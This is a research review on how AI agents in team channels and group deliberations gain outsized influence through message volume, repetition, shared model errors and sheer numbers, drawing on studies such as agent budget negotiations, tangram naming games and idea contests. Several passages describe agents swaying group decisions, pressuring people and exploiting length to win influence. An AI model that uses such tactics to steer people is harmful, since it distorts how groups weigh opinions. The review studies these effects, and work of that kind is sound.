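Weaver and colleagues conclude that, on average across their experiments, one person speaking three times had 90% of the effect of three people speaking once each. That seems to overstate the result, because the figure appears to come from comparing the raw ratings, and by that method even a single comment in this experiment had 75% of the effect of three people. It makes more sense to compare how much each version raised the rating above that for a single comment. One person's repetition raised the focus group rating by 0.77 points and three people raised it by 1.56, so repetition had about half the effect. In a smaller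 experiment with 60 students, about whether the music company Napster should hire an outside chief executive, one person's repetition had as much effect as three people.

Repetition can produce this effect even without new arguments. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Half saw the email once, and half saw it three times on the page, as if the software had duplicated it. Those who saw three copies estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, compared with 38% among those who saw one. The difference remained among students who correctly reported that there was only one writer and that the copies were identical.

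Weaver and colleagues think this happens because repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that many others share it. They tested this by asking 196 students to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Students who had read three comments about open space recognised related words, such as "tree", faster than students who had read one. Students who recognised these words faster also estimated more support for the opinion, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

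People can correct for repetition if they already know what a group thinks. Students who read a repeated call for a moderate position on abortion thought it was more popular in an invented Belgian party (63% against 43%), but not in the US Republican Party, whose views they knew. The correction doesn't always last. At Princeton, where students knew that most of their peers opposed adding professional schools, repetition had no significant effect when they estimated support immediately. When they spent five minutes reading an unrelated article before estimating, one student's repeated comments raised their estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 out of 7.

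This could easily happen in a channel. Suppose the agent ends each of its eight progress notes with "the app is on track for Friday." A colleague who reads them before lunch might remember afterward that "people" wanted Friday. The risk is probably greatest on new questions, where nobody yet knows what the others think.

People's estimate of a group's opinion is distinct from their own opinion. Weaver and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which three arguments from one fellow student persuaded students no more than a single argument did. Repetition may therefore change a decision mainly when people want to go along with the group or have to judge what it wants. The students acting as consultants to Napster had to judge what the group wanted, and repetition made them more likely to recommend an outside hire.

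### Who looks like the leader

People who talk more are also more likely to become leaders. Some psychologists argue that only the amount of talk matters, not its quality, which they call the babble hypothesis. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) studied small groups of students working on a task together. Speaking time had a direct effect on who emerged as leader, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. Gender also mattered, with men receiving about one more vote for leader than women on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021).

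Cause and effect are hard to separate here because groups give more speaking time to people they already respect, asking them questions and waiting for their answers. MacLaren and colleagues used a two-stage statistical method to deal with this, but, as Silicon Canals points out, no such method can remove every unmeasured influence in a live conversation. A 2025 follow-up, *Signaling with babble?*, studied 38 teams, with more than 190 people in total, on a different task, a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Again, people who spoke more seemed more like leaders. The study also suggests that listeners interpret speaking time differently for men and women, so the same amount of talk doesn't give everyone the same status.

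In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be* (2021), MacLaren suggests that interruptions, posture or changes in pitch, rather than speaking time itself, might explain why people who talk more seem like leaders. He also suggests that researchers may not yet have found a good way to measure the content of speech. An agent in a text channel has no posture or pitch, so if those cues make someone seem like a leader, long messages won't make an agent seem like one.

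The person who runs the agent is more likely to benefit. Ruth's manager thanked her for a decision that Lena had influenced most. Colleagues who see Ruth's agent working all day may also come to see her as in charge, although these studies didn't test that.

### Agents arguing over a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether agents gain influence by writing more. Each agent in the study interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. This is meant to let people contribute to many more policy discussions than they have time to attend.

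The main experiment used people simulated by a language model. In each discussion, five agents divided a budget among four priorities. For example, the priorities for AI and privacy were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and payment to people for their data. Each agent sent one message per round. After every round, a separate AI model called the Policy Writer drafted a budget, and its last draft was the group's decision.

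Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, because models refused to discuss biological research in the other 53. They randomly varied six things for each agent:

- the length of its messages, from about 5 to 100 words
- how cooperative it was
- how analytical its arguments were
- whether it asked for specific percentages, and whether it exaggerated them
- its place in the speaking order
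- which of five companies' models it ran on

The influence score compares the final budget with the one the simulated person wanted beforehand. It is 100 minus the percentage of the money that would have to move to turn one budget into the other. If the person wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chose 30, 30, 20 and 20, then 10% of the money would have to move, so the score would be 90.

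Longer messages brought the final budget closer to what the person wanted (p < 0.001). In a parallel experiment with another 6,000 discussions, in which all the agents ran on Google's Gemini models, every extra 10 words raised the score by 0.36 points (standard error 0.03). Anthis and colleagues report that this closely matches the main experiment. The table shows how much each change affected the score in the parallel experiment. For length, cooperation and analytical style, the effect is the estimated slope multiplied by the full range.

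| Change to one agent | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | +3.1 |
| Asking for the person's preferred percentages | +2.5 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.1 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | +1.8 |
| Most analytical instead of least analytical | –0.1 (not significant) |

The 3.4-point gain from the shortest to the longest messages means that, in a budget of $1 million, about $34,000 more would go where the person wanted it. That is more than half of the gain from having a representative in the discussion at all. The average score was 75.0 for a person's own group and 68.8 for other groups that had discussed the same topic without them, a difference of about 6.2 points.

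The experiment used a one-message-per-round rule to keep the discussion balanced, so it tested the effect of longer messages but not of more frequent ones. An agent in an ordinary channel can post as often as its settings allow, which could increase its influence or lead people to ignore it.

### Why the longer messages won

The final budget came from an AI model, so the result doesn't show that long messages change people's minds. The Policy Writer was a Gemini model instructed to write a policy that "reflects what the representatives said", with no instruction to give each representative equal weight. Long messages may have influenced it directly, or they may have persuaded the other agents, which could update their positions during the discussion. People may react differently, since Harkins and Petty's students weren't swayed by extra arguments from the same person.

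Longer messages may also have won because they had more content. An agent with 100 words can give three reasons and propose a split, while an agent with 5 words can do little more than name a priority. The effect of asking for percentages fits this explanation. Stating four numbers takes only a few words, but it had about the same effect as adding 68 words. To find out whether padding alone works, researchers would need to lengthen messages without adding arguments or requests, which Anthis and colleagues didn't do.

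The effect isn't necessarily unfair if extra content explains it. Anthis and colleagues note that some people have more detailed views on a topic and could reasonably want their agents to say more. But message lengths in the experiment were random, so the agents that gained influence didn't represent people who had more to say. The researchers also point out that anyone who learns about the effect could exploit it, and they mention a speaking budget as a possible remedy, which they haven't tested.

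The advantage of speaking later may come partly from how the Policy Writer worked. It wrote each new draft immediately after the last agent's message. It also had instructions to make real changes each time, usually by moving at least one priority by ten points, and the most recent request may have been an obvious source for those changes. In a workplace channel, an agent can reply to everything within seconds, so its message will often be the last one before someone asks for a summary.

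### How a summary carries volume into a decision

Many teams already use AI to summarise long threads, which can give an agent's messages influence they wouldn't otherwise have. People cope with an agent's volume by skipping its posts, and in the release example nobody opened the eight progress notes. A model that summarises the channel processes every post, including the ones people skip.

If the summariser gave each member space in proportion to the words they wrote, 80% of the summary would come from the agent and 5% from Lena. A good summariser would give Lena more space because everyone replied to her. But the budget experiment suggests that a summarising model can give more weight to members who write more, even when each has the same number of turns. A manager who reads only the short summary can't see that most of it came from one member or that volume played any part in it. Other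 agents may then use the summary as the starting point for their own work.

The summary may also hide disagreement. Before the budget task, Anthis and colleagues had agents write rules for governing groups of AI agents, in 1,000 discussions. The simulated people were satisfied so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest point allowed. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy in 90% of cases, but also in another group's policy in 69%. A list of rules can include something for everyone, so Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets, where money for one priority has to come from another and the wording can't hide disagreements. A prose summary of a team discussion is more like the list of rules, and its readers may not notice that it favours one side.

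This is still an inference from one experiment with one summarising model and a fairly simple prompt. An instruction to weigh members equally might remove much of the effect. In the charity chats, the summarising facilitator may have shifted donations in a related way, by restating some proposals and not others, but people made the final decisions.

### People in a discussion with agents

Anthis and colleagues also ran the process with 746 people in the United States. Each person tried three versions in random order, with a different topic each time. In one, they joined a discussion themselves with four agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then represented them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and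 6.1 for the single model.

This part of the study provides little evidence about length, because the agents had instructions to be brief. When people took part directly, most agent messages were meant to be 5 to 20 words long, and there were only three rounds. Even so, one participant wrote that "keeping up with the AI bots at the beginning" was difficult. A person who sends one message per round in this format has an equal share of the turns, but has to read four agent messages for every one they write. Another participant felt that their representative had been "steamrolled". These two comments don't show how common either experience was.

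People's own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 points after they took part directly and 13.9 points after an agent represented them. Some of that change probably came from thinking about the question a second time. The averages also don't show whether people moved towards the agents' positions, so they can't establish that the agents persuaded anyone.

Eighty percent of participants said they were at least moderately worried about the risk of manipulation. But people whose agents were less cooperative, and so tended to push harder for what they wanted, were more in favour of having a representative instead of taking part directly. Companies that build agents their users like may end up building agents that push harder.

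## When many agents say similar things

Suppose Omar and Lena add agents to the release channel that run on the same model as Ruth's. None of the three agents has information about the audit, and all recommend a Friday release. A colleague who skims the channel sees three recommendations for Friday, but the second and third add little evidence, because copies of one model tend to give the same answer whether or not it's right. Agreement among three people who had reached that view separately would be useful evidence.

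### One model, one set of mistakes

An agent's error on a question has a random part, which changes each time the model answers, and a systematic part, which every copy of the model shares. Suppose testing the app will take ten days and the model tends to guess six. Three agents might say five, six and seven. Their average is six, and asking thirty more copies wouldn't bring it closer to ten.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern for rough numerical estimates. The same model's answers to a question varied almost independently around its typical answer, so averaging them removed the random variation but not the error they shared. Switching to a different model helps only partly, because two models' typical errors correlated at about 0.65, even by measures that limit the effect of outliers.

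Models also often choose the same wrong answers on tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on one set of benchmarks and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Weak models could lower a majority vote's score even if their errors were unrelated, so the 87% figure is better evidence of shared mistakes.

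Similarity is harder to measure when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, a model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that the study had no human answers for comparison, and that answers to the same request look alike even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all the similarity. The 2026 paper also found that changing the prompt makes answers more varied,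 which suggests that agents with different instructions would be less alike.

Agents can also agree too easily once they start talking. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each agent one person's initial answer. In comparisons that adjusted for differences in participation or scoring, the agent groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Their agreement did not track accuracy. The agents started with the same range of answers as the people, so a shared starting opinion can't be the whole explanation.

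### Why people count copies as separate voices

Weaver and colleagues found that one person's repeated comments can make an opinion seem popular. Several speakers who rely on one source can have a similar effect. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some people read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts. Others read four optimistic articles that all cited the same expert, and a comparison group read one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article.

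Citing four different experts raised people's confidence in the optimistic view by 15 points out of 100 over the comparison group. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13, and the two-point difference was not significant. People generally remembered which experts they had seen, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. The effect was also much the same with essays by students, who were in no position to check the expert's claims, so it doesn't seem to depend on the reasonable assumption that four journalists had each checked them.

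In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, people on a mock social media site made this mistake after a few posts, giving independent and dependent agreement the same weight, but they gave independent agreement more weight as the posts accumulated. A colleague may therefore be more likely to overrate agreement among three agents than among thirty. The common source is also harder to notice with agents, because they can have different names and owners and may never mention which model they run on.

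### Twenty-four players and one shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, tested what happens as agents make up more of a group. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each member described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more money for higher scores.

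Nobody gave the group a vocabulary, so a shared description had to spread from pair to pair. People knew that agents might be taking part, but not how many. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can interpret images. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between members' sentences in the last round, adjusted for each member's usual similarity to the others.

| Agents | People | Agent proportion | Consensus | Change from the all-human group |
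|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.53 | –23.1% |
| 12 | 12 | 50% | 0.59 | –14.5% |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Consensus was high in both the group with three agents and the group with 18, but they agreed on very different descriptions. The three agents typically used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the 18 used words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much the descriptions compared the figure to something in the real world. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

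Chen and colleagues attribute the dip in the middle to who adapted to whom. With three agents, the agents tended to move towards the people's way of describing the figure, although three is too few to establish this statistically. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents more than the reverse. At 33.3% and 50%, neither side adapted fully, so two ways of describing the figure competed.

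Every member sent one sentence per round, so no agent could gain influence by posting more often. Each member's over-representation ratio for messages was 1, yet the agents still set the terms in the 75% group. Giving members equal turns therefore doesn't stop one kind of member from dominating. The eighteen agents in that group together sent 75% of the messages, so the study separates the effect of agent proportion from how much each agent posts, but not from the agents' combined output.

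An analysis of who moved towards whom also found no significant difference in influence between individual agents and individual people, although a few agents in the 50% and 75% groups were unusually influential.

### Whose words and whose ideas

Chen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much of the final description came from agents. The lexical contribution is about words. It covers the words that appeared in every one of the last five rounds. For each word, Chen and colleagues counted how often agents and people used it in the three rounds starting with its first appearance, and adjusted for the number of each:

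score = agents' uses per head ÷ (agents' uses per head + people's uses per head)

Suppose "triangle" first appears in round 2 of a game with eight agents and 16 people. By the end of round 4, agents have used it three times (0.375 per agent) and people four times (0.25 per person). The word's score is 0.375 ÷ (0.375 + 0.25), or 60%. The lexical contribution is the average score across all surviving words, with more weight for words the group used more often at the end.

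The conceptual contribution applies the same formula to ideas. Software breaks each sentence into objects, their attributes and the relations between them, then groups sentences with similar content. The conceptual-lexical ratio is the conceptual score divided by the lexical score, with 0.01 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. A ratio above 1 means agents contributed more to the group's ideas than to its wording.

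When agents made up 33.3% of members, their lexical contribution score was 60.7%. Chen and colleagues say that agents contributed 60.7% of the final words, but the score already adjusts for group size, so equal contributions per head would give 50%. As in the "triangle" example, a score of about 60% means that agents made roughly 43% of the early uses, which is more than their third of the membership but much less than 60.7%.

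The ratio in the same group was 0.599, which implies a conceptual contribution of about 36%. Agents influenced the words more than their share, but people still had more influence on the ideas. The ratio rose to 1.24 at 50% and 1.27 at 75%, where the conceptual contribution reached 100%. By this measure, no person was an early user of any idea that survived. But six people write only 18 sentences in three rounds, so an extreme score is easier to reach by chance.

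### Adopting and persisting

The agents' sentences were much more alike than the people's even before any interaction. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' shared training, which gave them a common starting point.

The study then measured members' adoption and persistence. Adoption is how much closer a member's sentence moves to a partner's from one round to the next. Persistence is how similar a member's sentence is to their own previous one. People adopted more than agents in the first 20 rounds and changed their behaviour more over the game. The agents' descriptions started close together and stayed fairly steady, which made them easy for everyone else to converge on.

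To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to keep their own wording. The third group used a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Agents (33.3% of members) | Consensus | Conceptual-lexical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
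| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents made the group agree less, but had more than twice the standard ratio. Imitative agents had less influence on the ideas without significantly changing how much the group agreed. Chen and colleagues think the weaker model had less influence because it couldn't describe the figure consistently from round to round, so people converged with each other instead. If that's right, better models may move groups more strongly towards their own descriptions. An instruction to the agents could also change whose ideas the group adopts without changing how many agents there are or how much they write.

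### Resistance to agents, and its limits

After the game, each person looked back at nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. People were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI (β = –0.463, 95% confidence interval –0.671 to –0.254), after accounting for the sentence's length and its similarity to their own and to the group's. They were more willing to adopt sentences close to the group's average, which Chen and colleagues interpret as pressure to conform.

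In the 75% group, the resistance reversed, and people were more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took to be AI. But they agreed less with the group's final description than people in the 12.5% group did (p = 0.004), so they seem to have gone along with a description they didn't much like.

People may have been reluctant to copy sentences they attributed to an AI because they disliked lists of triangles, rather than because they objected to copying an AI. They had only the sentences to go on when guessing which ones an AI had written. The regression also treats 495 answers as independent, although that number matches nine answers from each of the 55 people in the mixed groups. This makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

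### One group per condition

Chen and colleagues ran only one group for each condition. The eight group sizes (24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 in the main comparison, and 16 in each of the other three) add up to the 127 people they recruited. Their significance tests compare members within these groups, so the small p-values don't show that a second group with eight agents would also struggle to agree. One early "rabbit" that catches on could raise a group's consensus, so the dip in the middle and the recovery at 75% could partly be differences between the five groups. The 75% group also had only six people.

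All the agents came from one model family, and every group described the same figure. Nobody had a stake in whether the figure was a rabbit, whereas colleagues choosing a release date have reasons to resist agreeing. The participants came from universities in China and wrote in English, and people writing in a second language may be more willing to borrow a partner's phrasing.

The payment matters even more, because people earned money by matching their partners. In the 75% group most partners were agents, so copying the agents was a good strategy. The game shows how a shared vocabulary can form around agents, but it can't show that people would defer to them when being right matters more than matching.

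### Several agents against one person

Other experiments reward matching less directly. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The scripted arguments were the same however many agents presented them. People knew they were talking to AI.

Splitting one agent's arguments among three names can make them more persuasive. When agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who heard the same arguments from one agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some people who faced five moved further from the agents' position. The difference between one and three agents was significant for only one of the two topics, so the effect may depend on the subject.

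Disagreement among the agents weakens this pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, and then showed them advice from a panel of AIs. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, with an explanation written by GPT-4o. In the version with three advisers and 89 participants, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task, when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% to 75% of the time when only two were wrong.

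Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But Tsuchiya and Baba had deliberately chosen advisers whose predictions varied. Copies of one language model would probably agree more often for reasons unrelated to accuracy, so a team would less often see the dissent that helps people keep a correct answer.

Repetition can also make agents less persuasive. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people chatted with three GPT-4o agents. Unanimous opposition changed opinions fastest on factual questions. But when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, people often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their own view.

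### When copying the agents doesn't pay

People do the opposite of what the agents do when that gives them a better result. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 repeatedly chose between two roads, where more crowding meant a longer journey. Each day, a message named the road that had been emptier and warned that other drivers might switch to it. Nearly all agents running on GPT-5.4 mini responded by avoiding that road, which left it empty.

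Ezaki and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, ran eight groups for each of three mixes of people and agents. With 15 agents and five people, all 15 agents chose the same road in 80% of the rounds analysed, even though each decided separately. People took the emptier road 91% of the time, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

People adapted without knowing the proportion of agents. When it was 25%, 50% and 75%, their guesses averaged 63%, 67% and 69%. They could adapt anyway because they saw their own travel time after every round and could tell which road was faster. A team that picks a release date on its agents' advice, however, may not find out for weeks whether the advice was bad.

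## Choosing among ideas when agents supply most of them

After the release, Ruth's team asks the whole company for ideas for the next version. People send in 12 and agents send in 88. Lena has to choose one to build, but she has time to open only 20.

### Opening 20 ideas out of 100

If Lena opens 20 of the 100 ideas at random, she will read an average of 2.4 of the 12 human ideas (12 × 0.2). Without the agents, she would have read all 12.

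To find the chance that she opens no human ideas at all, take them one at a time. Lena leaves 80 of the 100 ideas unopened, so the first human idea has an 80/100 chance of being among those. If it is, 79 of the other 99 ideas are also unopened, so the second has a 79/99 chance, and so on for all 12:

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 69/89 ≈ 0.057

She therefore has about a 6% chance of seeing no human ideas. She will usually see two or three, but if the best idea in the pool is a human one, she has an 80% chance of never opening it.

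How much this matters depends on how good the agents' ideas are. If they are as good as people's, Lena will probably choose slightly better than before, because she reads 20 ideas instead of 12, but her colleagues will still have less say in what gets built. Real readers also don't open ideas at random, and their habits can make the results better or worse.

### Why the larger pool can win

A team that will build only one idea should judge a pool of ideas by its best idea rather than its average. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The best draw tends to be better when there are more draws, the average is higher or quality varies more, so a large pool can make up for a low average.

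Suppose people supply 10 ideas, with quality drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Agents supply 200 from a distribution with the same standard deviation but a mean of −0.5. The expected best of 10 draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For 200 draws it is 2.75, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare high values. The agents' best idea therefore has an expected quality of 2.25 (2.75 − 0.5), which is 0.71 higher than the people's best, even though the average agent idea is worse.

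That assumes Lena can recognise the best idea. Suppose instead that half of the variation in her scores is noise, meaning that each score is the idea's true quality plus a random error with the same variance. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The variance of the scores is 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The top score is expected to be 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 above the average in the human pool and 2.75 × 1.41 = 3.88 above it in the agent pool.
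2. Only half of that lead is real, on average, because the idea with the top score probably also had a lucky error. This leaves 1.09 and 1.94.
3. Subtracting 0.5 from the agents' figure gives 1.44.

The agents' advantage falls by half, from 0.71 to 0.35. Their lower average reduces their advantage by the full 0.5 however good the scoring is, while the benefit of a larger pool shrinks as the scores get noisier. If noise made up more than about 83% of the variation in scores, the ten human ideas would be the better pool.

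Both calculations also assume that somebody scores all 200 agent ideas. The table adds a reader like Lena, who scores only 20 of them.

| How well the reader judges | 10 human ideas, all scored | 200 agent ideas, all scored | 200 agent ideas, 20 scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1.54 | 2.25 | 1.37 |
| Half noise | 1.09 | 1.44 | 0.82 |
| No better than chance | 0 | –0.5 | –0.5 |

If Lena scores only 20 of the agents' ideas, she does worse in every row than with the ten human ideas. To do as well, she would need to read about 30 agent ideas if her judgement were perfect, and about 50 if her scores were half noise. Mixing the two pools doesn't solve this. If she read 20 of all 210 ideas at random, she would see about one of the ten human ideas, and the best of the 20 would average about 1.4, which is worse than she would do with the human ideas alone.

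### Are agents' ideas worse?

The mean of −0.5 for the agents' ideas is an assumption, and some evidence suggests that it is too low. Terwiesch and colleagues took 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021 for products costing college students $50 or less. They gave GPT-4 the same brief and collected 100 ideas, then another 100 after also showing it six successful ideas from earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's and 49% for GPT-4's with examples, with a similar spread in all three pools. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4, which is an old model as of December 2026.

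The gap was larger in a comparison of teams. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 114 human teams with many teams of language models on six problems, such as reducing plastic waste or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Five people rated 341 human-team ideas and 4,541 model-team ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing which were which. Creativity, the product of the two ratings, averaged 0.297 for the model teams' ideas and 0.151 for the human teams' ideas.

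That is a difference of 1.50 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is very large. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a random model-team idea would score higher than a random human-team idea about 86% of the time. Nearly all of the advantage was in novelty, and the two groups scored about the same for usefulness.

The highest-scoring model ideas also beat the highest-scoring human ones. The top 5% of model ideas scored above 0.47, compared with 0.31 for the top 5% of human ideas. The best model idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but that gap is partly due to the models having about 13 times as many attempts.

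The human teams may not have produced the best ideas people can, because they talked through each problem together and had up to 12 minutes to agree on one idea. An earlier experiment, *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006), found that people who worked alone and then pooled their ideas produced more ideas, and more original ones, than people who brainstormed together. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in the same style before raters saw it, which stopped them from rewarding polished writing but may have lost something from the human ideas.

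Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain away. It also doesn't depend much on using a team of models. A single model already scored between 0.253 and 0.306, and teams of six GPT-4.1 agents did no better than teams of three. Adding agents to a discussion may therefore give Lena more to read without improving the idea they settle on.

The two studies had different results on novelty. Terwiesch and colleagues' raters found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% to 37% against 41%). The difference may be due to newer models or to the instructions, since only Hu, Jiang and colleagues explicitly asked for creative ideas.

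Neither study tested a mixed team, and both relied on far more reading than people in a workplace would do. Terwiesch and colleagues collected about 20 ratings for each of 400 ideas, roughly 8,000 in all, and Hu, Jiang and colleagues needed about 25,000. The results show that agents can supply excellent ideas, but they don't show that someone in Lena's position would find them.

### Two hundred ideas that overlap

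The calculation for the larger pool treats the 200 agent ideas as independent draws, but if they come from copies of one model, many may be rewordings of the same few. If the pool held only 30 distinct ideas, the expected quality of its best idea would be about the same as for the ten human ideas, even with perfect scoring.

People's ideas overlap too, but *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) finds that, on its main measure, every model tested with a neutral prompt produced ideas that overlapped more than those of unaided people on the same tasks.

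How a team asks an agent for ideas greatly affects how varied they are. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of ideas. The students' ideas scored 0.773. Ideas from GPT-4o scored 0.679 with an ordinary prompt and 0.452 in independent sessions, the lowest of all the strategies tested. Five colleagues who each ask their own copy of the same agent may get similarly repetitive ideas. Giving the model random personas raised the score to 0.757, almost as high as the students'. Telling an agent instead to refine its ideas twice to make them bolder lowered the score to 0.575, because many of the ideas ended up sharing features such as scents.

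Generating more ideas also brought the model closer to the students' ideas. For each student idea, Terwiesch and colleagues found the closest one in a pool from GPT-4o. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The largest distance fell less, from 0.762 to 0.711. Generating more ideas is therefore useful even when they overlap, although someone has to read them all, and some human ideas may be difficult for a model to reach this way.

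### What people choose from a crowded pool

Research on brainstorming has found that people who produce more good ideas don't necessarily choose better ones. In Rietzschel and colleagues' experiment, people who had worked alone had more ideas to choose from than groups that had talked, but they selected no better ideas. Neither chose significantly better than chance, which puts both close to the bottom row of the table in the earlier example, where a larger pool brings no benefit.

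People in a workplace may choose better than chance, because they know their product and have a reason to choose well. But the result isn't a complete outlier. In their later paper, *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, Rietzschel and colleagues write that earlier research found the number of ideas correlated strongly with the number of good ones, but not with the quality of the ideas people selected. Part of the reason may be that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones, as Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) report in *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. If the agents' main strength is novelty, as in the comparison of teams, readers may pass over the ideas that make the larger pool valuable.

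Having more ideas to consider seems to strengthen this preference for the familiar. In *Distant search, narrow attention*, Piezunka and Dahlander (2015) studied how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The organisations had asked for suggestions in order to learn something new, but they were less likely to pay attention to unfamiliar ones, by three separate measures of unfamiliarity. The effect was stronger when they had more suggestions to deal with.

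In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easy emails first. He says many organisations feel pressure to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, which encourages staff to pick whatever they can do quickly. He advises aiming for around 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

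The study is observational, and it measured attention, not whether the organisations overlooked better ideas. A familiar suggestion may deserve attention because it is cheap to carry out and likely to work. The suggestions also predate agents. But readers should face much the same pressure whoever wrote the suggestions, and an agent can create that pressure in minutes.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that novel ideas take more effort to understand than familiar ones, so tired readers fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a known source or a well-written pitch. When AI adds more ideas to read, more readers tire and rely on these shortcuts. They also warn that readers may mistake the models' fluent writing for quality.

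The argument about tiredness fits the suggestion data, although De Freitas and colleagues present it as a framework and don't test it. The evidence on fluency is less convincing. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all 200 student ideas in GPT-4's style, and the average purchase rating rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. MBA students may already write good pitches, so polish could matter more for other people's ideas. It could also matter more when raters are working through a backlog, which these raters weren't.

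A team can reduce its reviewing load by deciding which ideas deserve a careful reading. De Freitas and colleagues describe an analysis by Kireyev and others of 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. Using a prediction model that combined experts' past ratings with ratings from a language model, the platform could have found every finalist while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if it had sorted them by average expert score. Most of the gain came from weighting the human ratings better. The reduction is useful but small compared with the growth in Lena's pool from 12 ideas to 100, because a 28% cut would still leave 72 to review.

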